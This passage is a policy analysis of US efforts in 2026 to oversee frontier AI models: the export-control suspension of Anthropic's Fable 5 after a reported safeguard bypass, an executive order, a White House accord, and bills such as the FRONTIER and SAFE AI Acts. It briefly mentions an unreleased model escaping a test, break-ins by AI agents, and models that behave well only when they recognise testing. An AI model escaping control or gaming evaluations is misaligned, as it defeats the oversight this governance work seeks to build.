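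The order's **suitability** depends on which of these aims it served. It worked as pressure for a fix, but it may have done little to protect against foreign intelligence services. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, and it found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce everything in Amazon's report. Sacks maintained that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, but the government published no evidence that would settle the disagreement.

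The order needed a separate justification for Mythos 5. Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, which Anthropic deliberately supplied with fewer safeguards. Officials' real concern about Mythos 5 was probably who had access, and removing doubtful organizations from the access list would have been a narrower remedy. *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that Anthropic had already cut off the telecommunications company without any threat of export controls.

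The order is weakest on **necessity**, because the department had several milder options:

- give Anthropic a few days to block the reported method, with close monitoring in the meantime
- send all cybersecurity requests to an older model and leave Fable 5 available for other work
- require licenses only for the countries named in the military intelligence rule
- exempt Anthropic's employees and vetted American organizations from the start

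Lutnick adopted much of the last option for Mythos 5 on June 26. By then he had concluded that Anthropic had appropriate safeguards, but the trustworthiness of its foreign employees had hardly changed in two weeks.

The government responds that it tried a milder course first. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to repair the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly." A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. If Sacks is right, the case for a temporary shutdown is much stronger. Even then, disputing a technical finding for a few hours does not show that Anthropic would have ignored an order to fix the flaw by Monday.

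The order hurt far more people than the suspected spies. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and security teams in the United States and allied countries lost a tool for finding their own weaknesses. A pause of a few days would be easy to defend if officials honestly feared a large cyberattack. But Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as applying "until further notice," and the longer the shutdown lasted, the more evidence officials needed to justify it.

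### Reasons, notice and review

Anthropic objected immediately in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that if every developer had to recall models for such flaws, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. It also said it had tested the safeguards with the government before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

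Anthropic did not object to officials having the power to stop a model, but wanted them to use that power through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. Several bills in Congress would create emergency powers of this kind.

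Acting quickly makes sense if a public model can help people break into banks or power grids, because attackers could keep using it during a consultation lasting months. Some secrecy also makes sense, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers find it. Neither reason justifies withholding details from Anthropic, which had to make the repair. Officials could have given its engineers the evidence in confidence and published a short summary once the fix was in place.

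Review within the government was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses models. Two Democrats and two Republicans had already requested that evaluation in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem, whether officials had tested competing models against the same standard, and what would lead the government to lift the restrictions.

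Courts offer challengers limited help because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Challengers must instead argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide, although judges can still hear challenges to short-lived actions that are likely to recur.

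More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the order was "on very shaky legal ground." Other critics thought the government was doing too little to set firm rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected in August that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology.

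### Voluntary schemes backed by a threat

McGuire was criticizing the framework created under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the NSA to use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

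The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Another section preserves powers that agencies already have, so the export controls on Anthropic did not contradict the order, but they did change what "voluntary" meant. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they did not follow the order's process.

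OpenAI was the next company to face this pressure. On June 26 it began a preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had been discussing the model with officials for a month and expected a gradual release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the limit as a government request and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default." OpenAI fully released the model on July 9.

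OpenAI avoided a shutdown because it showed officials the model early and accepted their limits before launch, although Anthropic had also told the government about its launch in advance. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. OpenAI had no published law to check the officials' demands against, as a company refused a license under such a law would, so it could only ask them what they wanted.

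The framework's August 1 deadline did not solve this, because the White House decided to share the framework's details only with participating companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the cyber tests classified is reasonable, since a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to do badly on them. There is less reason to hide who makes the decisions, how long they take and how a company can contest them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

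On September 29, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes them as internal controls on dangerous abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

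| | Legal force | What it asks of the company | Published standard for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order, June 12 | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | No access for foreign nationals without a license | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days before release to other partners | None; the test for which models are covered is classified |
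| GPT-5.6 request, June 26 | Voluntary, by OpenAI's account | A preview limited to approved customers | None |
| White House accord, September 29 | "Morally binding," in Trump's words | Four layers of controls and audits | None |

The accord goes beyond Illinois's audit requirement in one respect, because its auditor should assess whether the controls work. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A developer could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

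The accord also leaves open whether its steps could become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord did not limit the Commerce Department's claimed power over models, so a company that signed it could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic got in June.

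## Bills in Congress that would let officials order corrections

In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to stretch export rules to get a weakness in an AI model fixed. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills that would give officials explicit power to restrict dangerous models, and some would let officials tell a developer what to correct. As of early December 2026, none had become law.

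The most detailed bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

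### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
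| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety plan, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular reports on internal use |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The spending test would cover a company that has invested heavily but sells little, which the state laws' $500 million revenue test would not. The definition of an incident is broader than California's. It includes any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

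A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise all these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety plans, covering much the same topics as the state laws. The bill's wording leaves unclear whether these requirements could only specify what a plan must explain, such as who can copy the model's weights, or could also set a minimum level of protection, such as allowing no more than 50 people to copy them.

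The July text also has a drafting problem that one added phrase would fix. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that plans must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that creates the duty to have a plan does not mention them. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply to violations of that section, so a developer could argue that it can break the minimum requirements without being fined.

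### Verifiers who can only recommend

The FRONTIER Act would have private companies or nonprofits, called independent verification organizations, judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate. The Under Secretary would license them after finding that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are good enough. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would also examine models that a developer uses only internally. Each assessment would go through these steps:

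1. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary. It identifies any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary. It must also publish the report, with redactions.

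If new information undermines an earlier assessment, the verifier must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check a verifier's findings or see whether a developer has made the recommended corrections.

This goes further than the Illinois audit, because the verifier judges whether the plan is adequate as well as whether the developer followed it. But the July text does not clearly require the developer to make the corrections. It refers to "corrective action obligations," but its list of offenses does not include leaving a weakness in place. The list covers failing to hire a verifier, give it access, answer it or publish its report.

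A developer that refused would still take a risk. The Under Secretary would have a signed opinion that its safeguards were inadequate, and anyone harmed later could use the published version in a lawsuit. That may be enough to make a company worried about its reputation comply, but one that expects to fall behind its competitors if it complies may prefer the bad publicity.

The nonprofit Fathom, which developed and promotes this model of private verification, welcomed the bill but saw the same shortcoming in it. It asked Congress to let the government push companies to close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026).

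### Whether benefits outweigh the risk

Verifiers would apply a test that none of the existing frontier AI laws uses. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In the simplest version, a model passes if

B > p × L,

where B is the value of its benefits in a year, p the chance that it causes a catastrophe that year, and L the harm the catastrophe would do.

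Suppose a model produces $20 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in harm (both numbers are invented). If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual harm is $1 billion and the model passes easily. It would pass until the chance reached 2 percent a year, which many people would consider alarming.

Under the test, a developer could also skip cheap precautions. If a $5 million security upgrade would halve the 1-in-1,000 chance, it would prevent $500 million in expected harm each year. The British ALARP rule would require the upgrade, since it costs a hundredth of the expected harm it would prevent in the first year, but the FRONTIER test would not, because the model already passes without it.

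Comparing a model's risks with its benefits prevents a verifier from demanding zero risk, and it accounts for the lives that could be lost by keeping a useful medical model off the market. But the most capable models will often have both the largest benefits and the largest dangers, so the test would allow the most risk where a mistake would do the most damage. It also leaves unclear whether the developer's own profits count as benefits. Congress could keep the comparison and also require developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is not out of proportion to the risk it removes.

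Verifiers would also have to estimate p, which nobody can yet do well. If the benefits in the example were $5 billion, the result would depend on whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was above or below 1 in 200. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." An order could apply to the whole model or only to particular users, purposes or means of access, and could depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid a developer from connecting a model to the internet until a particular kind of monitoring is running, which is close to ordering a replacement measure.

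A provisional order would last 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding. Each order would have to include two things that the June order against Anthropic lacked: the conditions for lifting the order and a description of any correction that would remove the imminent danger.

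The developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

Putting the burden of proof on the Secretary is reasonable when an order could cost a company billions of dollars, but missing evidence would then help the developer. The verifiers' reports would reduce this problem by giving the Secretary more than the developer's account to start with. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

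How early a Secretary could act depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the catastrophe does not have to be close, so a Secretary could act against nearly any serious weakness. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and Fathom evidently understood the power more narrowly. If Congress wants officials to correct weaknesses early, it would do better to create a separate power for that than to rely on a disputed reading of an emergency power.

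The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This should discourage officials from improvising other restrictions, though they could still present the same concern as an export control issue.

### Trahan's revision

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let officials order specific corrections when a developer has not adequately reduced its risks. This would fill the largest gap in the July text. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

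The value of this power will depend on what triggers it, what limits it and how developers can appeal. If a verifier's negative opinion were enough to trigger an order, officials could act within weeks, but a private organization would in effect decide when the government uses its power. Requiring officials to make their own finding would take longer but make the order easier to defend in court. The revision could treat the verifier's opinion as a reason to investigate and still require the Under Secretary to explain why the developer's response falls short.

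Congress could limit these orders by requiring officials to state the result they want and accept any method that achieves it. It would also have to decide whether a developer must comply during an appeal. If an appeal put the order on hold, a developer could leave a weak safeguard in place for months by appealing. British offshore law avoids this by keeping a suspension in force while the operator appeals.

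The bill's July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its much wider override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

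The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, prefers a single national rule. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on his assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Overriding state laws would be easier to defend if the federal law could do more than they can. The July text would have barred states from requiring adequate safeguards, and it did not clearly give any federal official the power to require them.

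### The stronger bills and Anthropic's draft

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

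CAISI, the department's AI testing center, could also make a company specify and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The power is the broadest corrective one in any of the proposals. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process and describes the emergency authority as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

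Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on private verifiers. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

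A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, comes closest to letting officials specify corrections. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine new models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

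Senators have been negotiating another approach, which combines a duty of care with a power to demand proof that a developer meets that duty. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* names John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, as drafting a Senate bill on catastrophic risk. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected a bipartisan bill as early as mid-September, but Hashim and colleagues did not include one among the three serious bills under consideration in December.

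The main weakness of a duty of care is that courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt. A power to demand proof would correct this by letting an official ask for evidence before a release, and a developer that had none would face consequences. The developer would still design the remedy, and a judge would probably decide whether it was good enough.

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it had circulated its own draft bill. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly assess developers, who could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.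 Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier developers had done less, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had lost the use of two models for nearly three weeks in June, so it had an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

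| | Who judges adequacy | Who bears the burden | Who writes the fix | Main check on overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers; the Secretary in emergencies | The Secretary, for emergency orders | Verifiers recommend; an emergency order describes a correction | Expiry dates, hearing and court review |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Mostly the developer, whose model must meet set standards | The government sets standards and some limits | Due process, as promised in the outline |
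| MONITOR Act | The government, relying on private verifiers | In effect the developer, which needs approval | Probably the developer, to win approval | Testing by verifiers outside the government |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Shared: the developer supplies evidence; the agency must finish on time | The NSA | Release allowed if the government is late |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | The Commerce Department, to stop a model | Mostly the developer | A judge must approve any suspension |

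The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu hopes to pass before the end of this Congress, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, in which an unreleased model escaped from a test.

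### One weak security plan under three bills

A hypothetical developer has $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years. It sells a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Its safety plan promises "appropriate access controls" for the model's weights. In practice, 900 employees can copy the weights using only a password. The developer follows its plan exactly, but a thief with one stolen password could take the model and remove its safeguards. For $20 million, the developer could require physical security keys, limit access to 40 people, and restrict how fast anyone can copy data.

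Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would probably find the weakness, because it can inspect the systems and interview staff. Suppose it recommends all three corrections. On day 14 the developer accepts the one on keys but refuses the other two because they would slow down its researchers. On day 21 the verifier writes that this is not enough, and the Under Secretary receives that opinion by day 30. Under the July text, the developer could then refuse to do more unless the Secretary declared an imminent catastrophic risk. The revision would let officials order the access limit directly, without claiming that a theft was about to happen.

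The case could also end earlier if the verifier thought the model's benefits were large enough to outweigh the risk, even with 900 people able to copy the weights. The developer would then pass, although spending $20 million would remove most of the danger.

**Under the SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators would examine the model before the developer's staff began using it. If the government's standards limited access to weights, the model would fail without anyone having to estimate its benefits. But the evaluators might never look at the passwords if the standards covered only how the model behaves. Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, and until then the Secretary could use only the emergency power. Blocking the release would do little to prevent theft, since a thief would take the weights from the developer's own computers.

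Anthropic's draft requires developers to maintain what a company spokesperson called a "robust security programme," so this developer might already be in breach. But to suspend the model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. It would probably lose without evidence that someone was planning a theft, and a suspension would still leave the weights stored where they were.

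The best order here would limit access to the model's weights and leave the model on sale. It would address the weakness cheaply, and customers would notice nothing. The revised FRONTIER Act is designed for such orders. The SAFE AI Act could produce the same result through a general standard, with less argument over each company.

### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Supporters of private verification argue that competition will improve verifiers' methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." Verifiers can pay higher salaries than the government, and competing verifiers may try different tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could revoke the license of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

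Each developer would choose its own verifier, so a strict verifier could lose customers. With so few companies in the top tier, losing even one might put it out of business. The threat of losing its license would do little to offset this pressure if officials wait for something to go wrong. A verifier that approved a model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe.

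The bill also gives verifiers an opposing incentive. A verifier that approves a model that turns out to be inadequate can keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction, so it could protect itself by recommending every correction it can think of. Developers would then receive long lists in which the important items are hard to find. The *Nimrod Review* found a similar problem, with trivial hazards crowding out catastrophic ones. If officials could make such recommendations binding, they would have to decide which ones were worth ordering.

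The July text also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organizations would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the text protects even careless verifiers, which weakens their incentive to be careful. A cap on damages would have preserved more of that incentive.

Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for income, and they could use classified information. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. But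 government evaluators answer to political leaders, who may want to favor one company or punish another.

The case for government evaluators is stronger with only five companies, because the usual reason to use private inspectors is that there are too many firms for officials to visit, as with factories or restaurants. The government could still hire private specialists for particular tests. If Congress prefers private verifiers, it could make them less dependent on developers by having the Under Secretary assign them and pay them from a fee charged to every developer. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments would also help, particularly if a second verifier did a random selection of them.

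### Approval before release or correction afterward

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the approval model in most detail. He borrows from US regulation of new drugs and aircraft, which companies may not sell until a regulator has accepted evidence that they are safe. Under his proposal, only the largest AI projects would need approval, first before a large training run and again before release, and monitoring would continue afterward. He acknowledges that regulators would need reliable experiments and clear requirements for release, and that they would have to avoid burdening safe models.

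The need for approval gives a company a strong reason to fix weaknesses quickly, as it does offshore. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer without a complicated legal rule. Approval is the only real protection when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because no later order can recall the copies.

But AI regulators have no test as trusted as the clinical trials that drug regulators rely on. They might approve a model that behaved well only because it recognized it was being tested, or hold back a safe one because nobody could interpret its results. Models also change after release, and adding a feature or connecting a model to new tools may create a dangerous combination. Regulators who could approve models but not order corrections would have to either ignore the new problem or withdraw the model.

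The MONITOR Act's gate applies to release, so on its own it would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. Salvador's first gate would help prevent that, but officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use are a sensible compromise because evaluators could examine an actual model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework would go much further. AI companies would need a federal charter to operate, and high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities. The framework is not yet a bill and does not define an "AI company," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

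Approval and correction orders work better together than either does alone. Congress could require approval before a developer releases a much more capable model or publishes its weights, and use correction orders for everything else. This would concentrate delays on the releases where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

### Minimum standards or case-by-case review

ARI's federal blueprint, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, favors minimum standards that every covered developer would have to meet, regardless of its own safety plan. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and would leave officials to judge each developer's measures. ARI welcomed the July bill as an improvement on the previous draft but said it still needs critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*,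 2026).

Besides being clear and easy to enforce, a minimum standard treats competitors equally. Under case-by-case review, one developer might have to limit access to 40 people while a rival that officials had not yet reviewed still gave access to 900, gaining an advantage from the delay.

Review is more useful when nobody knows what a good safeguard looks like. Officials could write a reasonable standard for securing model weights now, because companies have protected valuable computer files for decades, but not an equally good one for detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions.

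Congress could therefore use different approaches for different risks. It could set minimum standards for model-weight security, incident reporting and evaluator access, and let officials review the rest case by case. If several developers received the same correction, the Under Secretary could make it a general standard. The yearly review of minimum requirements already in the July text would be a natural time to do this.

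### Who would do the work

All of these bills depend on an agency with enough staff who understand the models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring models to pass an assessment before release would work only as well as CAISI's capacity allows. If the agency is too small, it must either delay every release or approve models it has barely examined. The American AI Security Act would let developers release a model if the government's assessment is late. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let a future administration weaken the law by leaving the agency's posts empty.

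The FRONTIER Act would give its new office many duties but few resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office's only basis in the bill is a single line in the definitions. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules, on safety plans, verifiers, and significant changes to models and plans. The fees the bill lets the office charge developers would cover only the cost of running the registry, so Congress would have to fund the office's other work separately.

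The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on what triggers a review. Suppose five developers each release four new models a year, and a team of ten needs a month to examine each model. Two teams, or 20 people, could handle that. If each developer also made one substantial modification a month that needed the same review, the agency would need seven teams, or 70 people. The definition of a substantial modification could therefore matter as much as the agency's budget.

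Private verification would also involve a wait. Developers might not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and the licensing rules could take 180 days to issue. Even if a verifier were licensed the day the rules came out, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill's passage to hire it. Hashim and colleagues call a similar delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act.

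Congress could shorten the wait by using CAISI's researchers, who have already tested frontier models before release. A law could immediately give them access to the models and the power to order interim corrections while the new office wrote its rules. These orders should expire after a few months unless officials renew them with better evidence, since officials would have the least experience when they issued the first ones.
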